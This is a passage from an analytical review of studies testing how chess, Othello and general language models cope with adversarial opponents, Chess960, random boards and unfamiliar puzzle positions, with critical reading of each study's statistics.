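In each test game, the opponent played White and always moved legally, while the model answered with its first choice. The games began with ten moves from the model's own training games. There were five kinds of opponent, which the researchers call adversaries although two of them served as baselines:

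- One played random legal moves.
- One played the move that the model itself thought most likely for White.
- One played the legal move that the model thought least likely.
- One played the move that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible.
- The lookahead adversary tried each legal move and chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

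The table gives results for the models that learned only to predict the next move. A failure is any invalid output, such as an illegal reply or announcing the end of a game that isn't over. The last column comes from a version of the lookahead adversary that adds up the probabilities of different illegal replies.

| Training games | Legal-move rate in ordinary test games | Games with any failure, random opponent | Games with an illegal move, random opponent | Games with any failure, lookahead adversary |
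|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 61% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 9% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 96.4% | 82% | 72% | 100% |
| 8 million with Stockfish | 99.8% | 15% | 12% | 64% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 11% | 5% | 48% |

The lookahead adversary was the strongest against every model, usually by a wide margin. Choosing the moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability worked about as well as playing at random. Unfamiliar moves alone were therefore much less effective than moves chosen to cause mistakes.

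Some of the failures are weak evidence about how well the models learned chess. The researchers removed every training game longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves, and many models broke down soon after passing that length. Models of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the list of moves, and training never adjusted the numbers for places beyond the limit. The limit may also explain some of the false endings, since any training game that came close to it was about to finish. The limit matters most for the models that learned to spread their probability over all legal moves. The Lichess model of this kind failed in 91% of games against the random opponent, but those games lasted about 142 moves on average, close to the limit.

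Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests with a second network design, LLaMA, which handles positions in the list differently. It failed even more often overall, and most of its failures came before the limit, so the limit can't fully explain the failures.

Their results also raise doubt about whether the models use their internal boards to choose moves. Confusing the probe was a weak attack, and training the models to report the board hardly helped. When the attack made the Lichess model in the table play an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board only 19% of the time, so most of the errors didn't come from the board that the probe read. But the researchers read the board from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. They didn't edit an earlier layer, as Li and colleagues had done in Othello, so the models may still have used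 a board computed earlier.

### Why 99.9% legal isn't enough

The model trained on 10 million random games played legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. Yet the original lookahead adversary, which considers only the most likely illegal reply, made the model fail in 97% of games. The adversary can find these rare errors because on each turn it chooses from all the positions its legal moves would produce, while an ordinary game tests only one.

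If White has about 30 legal moves at each turn, the adversary examines 30 positions before every move. Its games against this model lasted about 26 White moves, so it examined roughly 780 positions per game. If mistakes occurred independently at the ordinary rate, the probability of at least one among those positions would be

1 − 0.9986^780 ≈ 0.66.

The adversary would then have an opportunity in about two thirds of its games, even if the model's mistakes were scattered at random. In practice it did better than that, probably because mistakes cluster in certain kinds of position and the adversary's earlier moves led towards them. About half of its successes were false endings, which may have been easier to produce than illegal moves.

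So a model can have a high average and still fail almost every time against a chosen sequence, as KataGo did with circular groups. The model has to play dozens of legal moves in unfamiliar positions before it fails, so failing once in 97% of such games doesn't mean that it knows only a few memorised lines. But a person who had learned the rules of chess wouldn't become so unreliable just because the opponent chose awkward moves.

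### Which training games held up best

Training on more games helped, whatever their source. Among the models that learned to predict the next move, those trained on the large Stockfish and Lichess sets failed least often. The chess model trained on only 500,000 high-quality human games failed every time against the lookahead adversary. The championship version of Othello-GPT, which was trained on expert games, had even fewer, so a lack of data may explain much of why it did so much worse in the Othello results.

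The Lichess model's advantage is also smaller than the overall failure rates suggest. Against the random opponent, it failed in 11% of games, compared with 67% for the model trained on 10 million random games. For illegal moves alone, the figures were 5% and 9%. The Lichess model's games were also about half as long, presumably because it had learned to checkmate a random opponent quickly, so both models made an illegal move roughly once every 500 to 600 moves.

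Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model held up well because its own good moves kept the game close to familiar positions. They tested this by starting its games with random legal moves that were not in its training games. The original lookahead adversary had made the model fail in about 39% of games from its normal openings. The failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, counting both players, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Against the random opponent, it rose from 11% to 50%.

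Much of the model's apparent reliability therefore depended on starting from openings like those it had learned. Even after 60 random moves, though, it failed somewhat less often than the model trained on random games, which failed against the same adversary 97% of the time when starting from its own familiar openings.

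## Chess networks tested on rearranged starting positions

The Othello and chess models above had to work out the board from a list of moves, and researchers mostly tested whether the moves they chose were legal. Other chess networks receive the board itself, so researchers can give them any arrangement of pieces, including ones that never occur in ordinary games, and check whether their moves are good as well as legal. If a network plays without search, its moves depend only on what it learned in training.

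### Copying Stockfish without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to evaluate the positions in 10 million human games from Lichess, about 530 million positions after they removed duplicates. They trained some transformers to predict Stockfish's best move out of 1,968 conceivable moves. They trained others to take a position and a legal move and predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play with one of these, a program uses it to score every legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

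The move-scoring networks played better. When the researchers trained small networks on the same million games, the move-scoring network chose Stockfish's move in 63.0% of test positions and the best-move network in 56.7%. The move-scoring network was nearly 500 Elo points stronger, but it had some 30 times as many training examples, one for every legal move in every position. With equal numbers of examples, it was still about 250 points stronger.

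But the move-scoring network hadn't learned which moves were legal. When it could choose from all 1,968 moves, its top-scoring move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, compared with 99.5% for the best-move network. It had never been trained on illegal moves, so its scores for them were arbitrary. This doesn't matter in a game, because ordinary program code supplies the list of legal moves, so a network's legal-move rate is a poor guide to how well it plays.

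Recall of exact positions explains very little of these networks' skill. The largest, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Of the test positions from ordinary games, 14.7% had appeared there, mostly positions from the first few moves. The network could still have memorised many patterns that recur in slightly different positions.

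Ruoss and colleagues also tested the effect of training a network on common openings more often. They had removed duplicate positions from the original training set, so the ordinary starting position appeared only once, although all 10 million games began with it. They trained another small network on data in which each position appeared as often as it does in real games. It solved 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the network trained without duplicates.

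This resembles the proverb, since more practice with common openings went with worse play elsewhere. However, the network may have played worse because it saw fewer different positions, not because it became rigid. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, so every repeated opening replaced a different position that the network could have learned from. A student who spends every evening on the same five joseki also misses the chance to study other positions, even if the joseki themselves do no harm.

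### A drop of 500 points in Chess960

Ruoss and colleagues then tested a small move-scoring network, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The network was rated 2054 in ordinary fast games on Lichess, mostly against other programs, and 1539 in Chess960 against programs. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would score about 5% against one rated 2054. The researchers concluded that the shuffled positions were too different from the training positions for the network to handle.

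The ratings are not on the same scale, though, because Lichess rates Chess960 separately and different opponents play it. Opponents can make a large difference to a rating. The 270-million-parameter network was rated 2299 against mostly programs and 2895 against only humans in the same game. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap arises because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings are poorly matched.

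So the network probably did get worse in Chess960, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Legal moves and good moves on unfamiliar boards

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) covers many more kinds of unfamiliar position. The detailed figures come from the study's first version, dated October 2025. The researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the best move, using Ruoss and colleagues' design and about 525 million of their positions. They excluded from training any boards that can arise only through promotion, in which a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, and tested the network on such boards.

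The table shows how often the network's first choice was legal, and how often it was also Stockfish's first choice.

| Positions | Legal | Same as Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles of kinds missing from training | 99.6% | 68% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards crowded with knights | 90% | 2% |

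The network followed the rules far more reliably than it found Stockfish's move. On the deliberately extreme boards crowded with knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal but almost none matched Stockfish's choice. The 2026 version of the study describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

It makes sense that the rules would be easier to carry over than the ability to choose good moves. A bishop moves diagonally wherever it starts, and the network had seen bishops and knights on nearly every square in the middle of ordinary games, but whether a bishop move is good can depend on all the other pieces.

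The few illegal moves in the unusual puzzles all involved pinned pieces, which can't legally move away because that would expose their own king to attack. The network moved a pinned piece illegally in four of the 342 puzzles that had one on the board. In one of these, the black queen on d5 could apparently give checkmate on g2, but a white queen on b3 pinned it to the black king along the diagonal. The network moved the black queen to g2 anyway. This is much like starting a joseki that fails because of a ladder breaker, except that here the distant piece makes the move illegal and not just bad.

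During training, the network first learned to move its own side's pieces, then to choose a legal move on ordinary boards, and slightly later to do so on unusual ones. Most of the improvement in legality came within the first tenth of training.

### How much agreement with Stockfish to expect

The second column of the table is harder to interpret than the first because a position often has several good moves. To check how consistent Stockfish is, the researchers compared two versions of it on 100 ordinary test positions. The newer version chose the same move as the older one, whose moves had been used as the correct answers, in only 63 of them. The network's 56% is therefore close to the agreement between two versions of Stockfish, and many of its moves that didn't match were probably about as good.

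Puzzles are different because they have only one good move at each turn. The newer Stockfish found that move in 99.2% of the unusual puzzles. So although the network agreed with Stockfish more often in the puzzles (68% to 71% of the time) than in the ordinary positions (56%), it probably made more real mistakes in the puzzles.

The comparison between the two kinds of puzzle is fairer. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The difference was also small when the network had to find every move of the solution. It solved 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unusual ones, so the unusual boards hardly hurt its tactics.

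This is good evidence of generalisation, but only to moderately new boards. An extra piece from a promoted pawn is unusual, but forks and checkmates work the same way with it on the board. The puzzles don't test whether the network changes its move when something unfamiliar makes a different move best.

### The network's first moves in Chess960

Chess960 starting positions usually have several good moves, so 23% agreement with Stockfish doesn't mean that the other 77% of the network's moves were bad. The moves themselves are more informative. The researchers counted them for the 959 starting positions other than the ordinary one:

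| First move | Network | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to d4 | 360 | 150 |
| Pawn to c4 | 335 | 117 |
| Pawn to e4 | 70 | 148 |
| Pawn to f4 | 44 | 124 |
| Other pawn moves | 42 | 394 |
| Knight moves | 74 | 26 |

The network moved a pawn to d4 or c4 on 72% of the boards, compared with 28% for Stockfish. Stockfish often pushed a pawn near the edge of the board, presumably to let out the shuffled pieces behind it, but the network hardly ever did. It seems to have played the same few first moves almost regardless of how the pieces were arranged.

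A program that always moved a pawn to d4, without looking at the pieces, would have agreed with Stockfish on 150 boards (16%), not far below the network's 23%. All of its moves would have been legal.

But the network adjusted its moves to the arrangement of the pieces to some extent. If the same moves had been randomly shuffled among the boards, they would have matched Stockfish's only about 12% of the time, and the actual rate was nearly twice that.

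The counts for the network add up to 925, which leaves 34 boards, or 3.5% of the total. This matches the share of illegal moves, so the missing moves are probably the illegal ones. A pawn can always advance one or two squares from its starting place, so the mistakes almost certainly involved the pieces on the back row. The network may have tried to move a knight from a square where one normally stands, but there are no published details.

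The study also checked whether the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best, and for starting positions the answer was yes in 84% to 88% of cases. This is much less impressive than it sounds. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, so there are at most 20 legal moves. Players rarely move a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12 sensible moves. Choosing one of those at random would land in the top ten about 83% of the time. (Stockfish did move a pawn one square on 85 of the 959 boards, so the figure is approximate.)

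None of these measures shows how much the network's moves weaken its position. The researchers could have measured this with Stockfish, as Shin and colleagues did with Leela Zero for the moves of go professionals. If c4 is nearly as good as Stockfish's move on most boards, a habit of playing it does little harm.

### Whole games in three variants

The researchers also entered the network in three tournaments against the five weakest settings of Stockfish, one each in ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. Horde is a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all the pawns, and White wins by checkmate. Stockfish can't play without a king to attack, so the researchers used a related program, Fairy-Stockfish, for Horde. The network also played on Lichess against whoever accepted a game.

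| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Legal-move rate in tournaments | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |

In the tournaments, the network's rating was about 105 points above the average of the five Stockfish settings in ordinary chess and about 130 below it in Chess960, a drop of roughly 240 points relative to the same opponents. This is the most reliable measure of the network's loss of strength, since Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games.

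The drop can't have come from bad opening moves, because in the Chess960 tournament Stockfish had already made ten moves when the network took over. If the network had only lost its stock openings, it should have played about as well as usual from that point. The unfamiliar arrangement apparently kept causing trouble later in the game, perhaps because pieces still stood on unusual squares or the pawns had advanced in unusual ways.

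The tournament skipped the opening, so it also left out the positions in which the network's habits were most visible. The network's legal-move rate was 99.36% in these games, compared with 96% on the starting positions. It might have done worse if it had played its own openings.

The fall from 99.92% to 99.36% is still noticeable, because it means eight times as many illegal attempts. If the errors were independent, a network making 40 moves per game would attempt at least one illegal move in about 23% of Chess960 games and 3% of ordinary chess games.

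In Horde the network won 76 of its 500 games. (The study's text gives 76 as the number of wins with Black alone, but the table of individual results shows 31 wins with White and 45 with Black.) It finished last, but did better than one might expect from a network that had never seen 36 pawns or a side without a king. The researchers noticed that it captured pawns eagerly when playing Black. Capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could do this without understanding the new goal. Horde also changes the rules for winning, and the study doesn't establish how well a player who understood ordinary chess should do in it at first.

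### Did the human opponents lose their openings too?

On Lichess, the network's ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same. The researchers suggest that this is because humans rely heavily on patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens them as much as it weakens the network. Shuffling does not weaken Stockfish, which would explain why the network fell behind in the tournament.

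This could be true, but the Lichess games are weak evidence for it. Only 14% of the network's ordinary games were against humans, so its ordinary rating mostly reflects how it did against other programs. In Chess960, most of its opponents were human. Even with the starting position unchanged, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had a rating almost 600 points higher against humans than against programs. The change of opponents alone could therefore have raised the Chess960 rating and hidden a real loss of strength.

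The Chess960 rating also seems inconsistent with the network's results. The network won 23% of its Chess960 games and drew 14%, for a score of 30%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041 should be rated about 1890, over 300 points above the network's 1571. For ordinary chess, the same calculation gives about 1530, close to the network's actual rating. Perhaps the Chess960 opponents varied too much in strength for their average to be useful, or perhaps the rating hadn't settled after only 100 games.

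Draws also complicate the comparison. The network's only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. It drew 41% of its ordinary games on Lichess but only 14% of its Chess960 games. If it drew games it was winning by repeating positions, its ordinary rating understates how well it chose moves, and the gap in skill between ordinary chess and Chess960 is larger than the gap in ratings.

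The network ranked above 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960. But people who choose Chess960 may be stronger or weaker than the average Lichess player, so this doesn't settle the matter either. A better test would have the same humans play the network in both games. If the explanation is right, the network's score against them should stay about the same while its score against Stockfish falls.

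### The way the board enters the network

The network's trouble with shuffled pieces might come partly from its design. Both studies give the network the board as a single line of 77 symbols, one for each of the 64 squares and the rest for details such as whose turn it is. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chessformer* that this format suits chess badly. Two opposite corners of the board are at the far ends of the line, although a bishop can move from one to the other in a single turn.

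Monroe and colleagues' own network treats the 64 squares as separate items and adjusts the connections between them according to the position. Adding this design to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, made it more than 100 Elo points stronger. A network that represents diagonals and knight moves more directly might also cope better when familiar pieces start on unfamiliar squares, but the researchers were aiming at strength and at predicting human moves in ordinary chess.

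Part of their criticism may also be mistaken. They say Ruoss and colleagues' network uses a fixed scheme that weakens the connection between symbols far apart in the line, but Ruoss and colleagues write that their network learned how to represent each place in the line during training. If so, the network doesn't have to treat opposite corners of the board as distant, though it still has to learn from examples which squares are connected.

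### Learning from puzzles or from games

The shuffled boards had unfamiliar piece placements, but a position can also be unfamiliar in the kind of problem it poses. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three versions of a small network called KinGPT to predict the best move. One learned from puzzles, one from games that Stockfish had played against weakened versions of itself, and one from both. Tang then tested them on 300 puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within three moves. These contained 600 positions to solve, none of which appeared in the puzzle training set.

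| Source of training positions | Number of positions | Correct moves | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Stockfish's games | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

A network trained only on games could solve hardly any puzzles, although both tasks required finding the best move. At first, this seems an extreme case of learning that doesn't transfer. Tang argues that such results show how brittle chess-trained language models are, and that the kind of position they train on is a dominant factor in whether they play legal moves.

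The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the puzzle set was about 244 times larger than the game set. The network trained on games also had less variety to learn from than one might expect from 54,681 positions, because they came from only 1,050 games and full-strength Stockfish played in all of them.

The network trained on games had far fewer positions to learn from, and more repetition didn't make up for this, because going over a small set of positions many times is a better way to memorise them than to learn chess. This network processed 25 billion characters of text, compared with 500 billion for the one trained on puzzles. But that was about 457,000 characters per position against 37,000, so it went over each of its positions about 12 times as often.

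Ruoss and colleagues' results suggest that KinGPT's game set of 54,681 positions was too small for a network with 25 million parameters. When they trained networks on 10,000 games, or about 590,000 positions, those with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games. KinGPT's game set was less than a tenth the size of the 10,000-game set.

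Its legal-move rate supports the same conclusion. A network that proposes an illegal move more than 70% of the time has barely learned how the pieces move, so it had little chess skill to carry over to puzzles. Tang didn't publish its legal-move rate on ordinary game positions. If that rate was also low, the network had learned very little, but if it was close to 100%, the change from games to puzzles would be a much more likely cause of its poor puzzle results.

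Networks trained on games have also learned to solve puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues' small best-move network, trained on about 55 million positions from games, completely solved 65.7% of its test puzzles. The larger best-move network from the 2025 study, also trained on game positions, found the right first move in 71% of ordinary puzzles. Tang's puzzles were different, but the gap between 2% and these figures is too large for that to explain.

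Tang concludes from this result only that a network may need many game positions to become good at puzzles. That seems fair. KinGPT needed fewer than 14 million puzzle positions to do well on puzzles, and it may well need more game positions to reach the same level, because most of them contain no forced checkmate to learn from.

The network trained on puzzles is more relevant to the question of rote learning. The test positions weren't in its training data, so it wasn't recalling exact boards. But the same mating patterns recur throughout a collection of 13 million puzzles. In a separate test on 20 types of puzzle, the version trained on both sets chose the right first move in 91% of back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen traps the king behind its own pawns. It did so in only 48% of puzzles about trapping a piece, which can happen in many more ways. One would expect this gap if the network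 relied heavily on recurring patterns, although trapping a piece may also just be harder.

On the mating puzzles, KinGPT did far better than ChessGPT, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters, trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess. ChessGPT's better version found 27.9% of the moves. Tang takes this as a warning against treating puzzle scores as a measure of chess understanding, because a network trained only on puzzles can score highly.

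Tang says KinGPT can't generalise beyond puzzles, but reports tests only on puzzles. Full games would be a good test because most game positions, unlike puzzles, have no winning move. A network trained only on puzzles might keep sacrificing pieces for attacks that fail. To separate the effect of the kind of position from that of the amount of training, Tang could train one network on 54,681 puzzle positions and another on the same number of game positions, then test both on puzzles and games. Repeating this with several million positions of each kind would show whether the difference shrinks with more training data.

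## General language models on familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

The networks in the last two sections learned only from games, and researchers knew what was in their training data. General language models such as GPT and Claude learn chess from a huge collection of text that includes chess books, forum discussions and recorded games. Their developers don't publish this text, so a tester who wants unfamiliar positions has to guess which ones it contains or create positions too strange to be in it.

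### Swapping the knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of language models on an altered chess starting position. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) It took 11 kinds of task that the models could often do and changed one of the usual assumptions in each, for example by asking for sums in base 9. In the chess task, the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. The altered version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. White's knight on g1, which often moves to f3 at the start of an ordinary game, now starts on f1, so it can go to g3 but not to f3.

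Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so guessing would score 50%. When told to think step by step, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess. After the swap it was right 53.6% of the time, which on 400 questions is hard to distinguish from guessing. Without that instruction, it scored 73.8% in ordinary chess and exactly 50% after the swap. Three other models scored at most about 60% even in ordinary chess, so their scores had little room to fall towards chance.

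GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, so it had registered the change. It also didn't ignore the change when judging openings. Every opening that was legal in one version was illegal in the other, so a model that still judged by the ordinary starting position would have scored about 12% after the swap. GPT-4 could apparently identify where the pieces stood but couldn't use that information reliably over four moves.

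This is good evidence that GPT-4's accuracy in ordinary chess depended on familiar openings. The pieces move the same way in both versions and the openings are equally short, so the altered task is hardly more difficult. Wu and colleagues suspected that people could manage such changes given enough time, but didn't test this. They also warned against treating reasoning and recitation as the only possibilities, because in most of their other tasks the models did worse after the change but still better than chance. The models are from early 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

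### Known openings, random moves and random boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked newer models for good moves as well as legal ones. They prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Known openings had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Books and websites discuss many of them, so a model could plausibly remember a good move.
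- Random-move positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the ordinary start. None was in the database, but most of the pieces were still on the board and many stood on familiar squares.
- On random boards, a program had placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It rejected positions that broke basic rules, such as those with a pawn on an impossible square, and those where the game was already over.

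The models received each position as a line of text in a standard chess notation, and had to name the best move with a short justification. Stockfish then measured how much the move had cost. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the centipawn loss of a move is

loss = min(max(0, b − a), 1000),

where b is Stockfish's evaluation before the move and a its evaluation afterwards, both from the mover's point of view. The best move has a loss of 0. A loss of 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and a loss of 300 is roughly a knight or bishop given away for nothing. The formula caps the loss at 1,000, and an illegal move also counts as 1,000.

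Pleiss and colleagues summarise how well a model generalises by dividing its average loss on unfamiliar positions by its average loss on familiar ones. A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that the model plays about as well on both.

The ratio can be misleading because it improves when a model plays worse in the openings. At the lowest reasoning settings available, Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns in known openings and 729 on random boards, a ratio of 52. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 35 and 830, a ratio of 24. Gemini played better on both kinds of position, but the ratio makes Claude look more than twice as good at generalising. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, has a ratio of about 1.5 because it played terribly everywhere. Pleiss and colleagues say that the ratio is meaningless for a model that plays no better than at random in familiar positions. That excludes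 GPT-3.5 but doesn't fix the comparison between Gemini and Claude, so the losses themselves are more useful than the ratio.

### Illegal moves on random boards

The table shows how often the models made illegal moves. The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as a starting square and a destination, while the others are for ordinary chess notation.

| Model | Known openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
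|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, lowest reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Pleiss and colleagues rightly regard these rates as their best evidence. The best move in a strange position may be hard to find, but the rules are the same as in any other. Someone who has learned them might need longer on a random board but shouldn't start making illegal moves. The researchers didn't test human participants, but they cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time on a simplified task of spotting checks, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols.

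However, the random boards also made the rules harder to follow. The player to move was in check on 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the known openings. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. A model that knew how every piece moves but overlooked checks would seem nearly perfect in the openings and fail on about half of the random boards.

In one of the study's examples, White is in check but has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. The right move is king to b6, which escapes the check and leaves Black unable to stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, which is illegal because it leaves the king in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also failed to address the check and captured with a knight. With moderate reasoning, it responded to the check with a legal capture, but this let Black stop the pawn and worsened White's position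 by 992 centipawns. A program that picked legal moves at random chose the same capture.

Checks don't explain all the illegal moves. With every position involving a check excluded, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still made illegal moves on 52% of random boards and in 33% of random-move positions. The rates rose for all the other models too, though by less than in the table. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, checks account for nearly all the failures. It moved illegally on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on only 0.9% of the rest. So it could follow the rules on boards unlike anything in ordinary chess, except the rule that a player must get out of check, which it rarely needs in the opening. The chess network that moved pinned pieces in unusual puzzles failed in a similar way.

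Claude's illegal-move rate of 72% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, or about 770 English words. On 40% of the random boards, Claude started to reason in words, though the instructions told it to give only the formatted answer, and ran out of space. The researchers counted these replies as illegal moves. Without them, the rate was 54%, which could be too low if the boards where Claude ran out of space were harder than average.

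### How much harder the random boards are

The quality of the moves is weaker evidence than their legality, because good moves may be harder to find on random boards. To check this, Pleiss and colleagues gave the same positions to Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), with two seconds for each. Its average loss was 25 centipawns over all the positions, and the averages for the three kinds of position ranged from 3.9 to 53.7.

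The study's text doesn't match these figures to the kinds of position, but the lowest is almost certainly for the known openings. Individual losses there varied very little, as expected in quiet positions where few sensible moves lose much. The overall average implies a figure of about 18 for the remaining kind. The 53.7 is probably for the random boards, where one overlooked capture can decide the game and losses vary enormously. If so, Lc0's ratio is about 14, and it would look like a poor generaliser by this measure despite being far stronger than any of the language models.

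Difficulty must therefore explain part of the pattern, but the comparison with Lc0 doesn't measure how much. Lc0 learned from self-play starting from ordinary chess, so random boards are unfamiliar to it too, which may account for some of its own loss. Its lack of illegal moves isn't a useful comparison either, because ordinary program code gives it the list of legal moves.

Centipawn loss also penalises mistakes too heavily when one side is far ahead. A player with a large lead can make a move that lowers the evaluation by 600 centipawns and still win easily. Random placement often gives one side much more material than the other, whereas known openings are almost perfectly balanced.

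Pleiss and colleagues also compare the models with a player who picks legal moves at random. They conclude that, without extra reasoning, GPT models on random boards do no better than that player, even ignoring the models' illegal moves. This comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5's legal moves came mostly from boards where it was not in check, while the random player's average covers all 500 boards. Captures and threats matter differently when a player has to answer a check. A fair comparison would score the random player only on the boards where GPT-5 found a legal move.

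The study also doesn't test ordinary positions that a model is unlikely to have seen. The researchers simulated 50 games of strong moves and found that after about move nine, some positions were no longer in the database, and by move thirty, hardly any were. These middle-game positions would be new but still contain familiar structures. Without testing them, one can't tell how much of the decline comes from positions being new and how much from their being bizarre. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing rare positions that could really occur, with the same material and number of legal moves as the familiar ones.

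### Whether reasoning only amplifies memory

GPT-5 was the only model the study tested at two levels of reasoning. With moderate effort it lost an average of 12 centipawns in known openings, which is very good play, and 299 on random boards. The table compares these results with those at minimal effort. Several figures are approximate because they were worked out backwards from the study's percentages.

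| GPT-5 | Known openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Loss with moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Reduction in centipawns | 40 | 420 | 547 |
| Reduction in per cent | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens used with moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies memorisation, and they give three reasons. Reasoning reduced the loss by the smallest percentage on random boards. The ratio of the loss on random boards to the loss in known openings grew from about 16 to 25. Each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in known openings but by only 3.8% on random boards.

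The last comparison is the weakest because most of the difference comes from dividing by a larger number of tokens. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random board, and no reduction can exceed 100%, so even perfect moves would have given a reduction of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the figure for known openings. Each 1,000 tokens saved about 12 centipawns in known openings, 36 in random-move positions and 32 on random boards.

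The other two reasons depend on measuring improvement relative to the baseline. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most on random boards, where it saved more than five pawns per move. The absolute measure may be unfair in the other direction, because GPT-5 already played well in the openings and had little left to gain. But by either measure, reasoning helped more in random-move positions than in known openings, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly amplified memory. It also eliminated illegal moves in the random-move positions.

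Much of the remaining loss on random boards also comes from the penalty for illegal moves. If 12% of moves are illegal and each counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, they add about 120 centipawns to the average. GPT-5's legal moves on these boards lost about 186 centipawns on average, which is still poor play and far worse than Lc0's. Even after writing the equivalent of 51 pages about a single position, GPT-5 sometimes missed that its king was under attack.

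So the results fit a simpler explanation, in which reasoning lets the model work through a position step by step, but unreliably, and an unfamiliar position gives it more to work through. Memory probably still helps during this reasoning, for instance in choosing which moves to examine. The experiment can't separate the contributions of reasoning and memory because it measured only the final moves.

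A similar problem affects the study's claim that progress is slowing. The average loss on random boards fell by only 5.7% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning, and reasoning was one of the main changes between the two models. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 67% below GPT-4o's.

### How strong language models are now

A whole game leaves known openings after a few moves, so scores on selected positions don't show how well a model plays from start to finish. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. The opponents included a program that chose legal moves at random and Maia-1100, a network rated about 1600 on Lichess and trained to imitate amateur players.

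No language model beat Maia-1100. In the study's pool of players, Maia-1100 was rated 2220 and the random player 1524. The best language model, OpenAI's o3, reached 1948, and several models finished below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games by answering in the wrong format or making illegal moves. On chess puzzles, o3 solved 55.6% and Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. No other general model solved more than 14%.

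In one condition the models saw only the moves of the game so far and had to work out the board. This lowered the legal-move rates of models that reason at length, from 98% to 87% for o3 and from 83% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1. Lists of moves might have helped a model that relies on remembered games, since they are far more common in its training data than descriptions of boards. However, the test positions came on average 47 turns into the conversation, when a remembered opening is little use. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long reasoning phase, made legal moves about 72% of the time in both conditions. Liu and colleagues suspected that it was mostly guessing a continuation from the last move instead of reconstructing the board.

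The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, but its results are for models from 2025.

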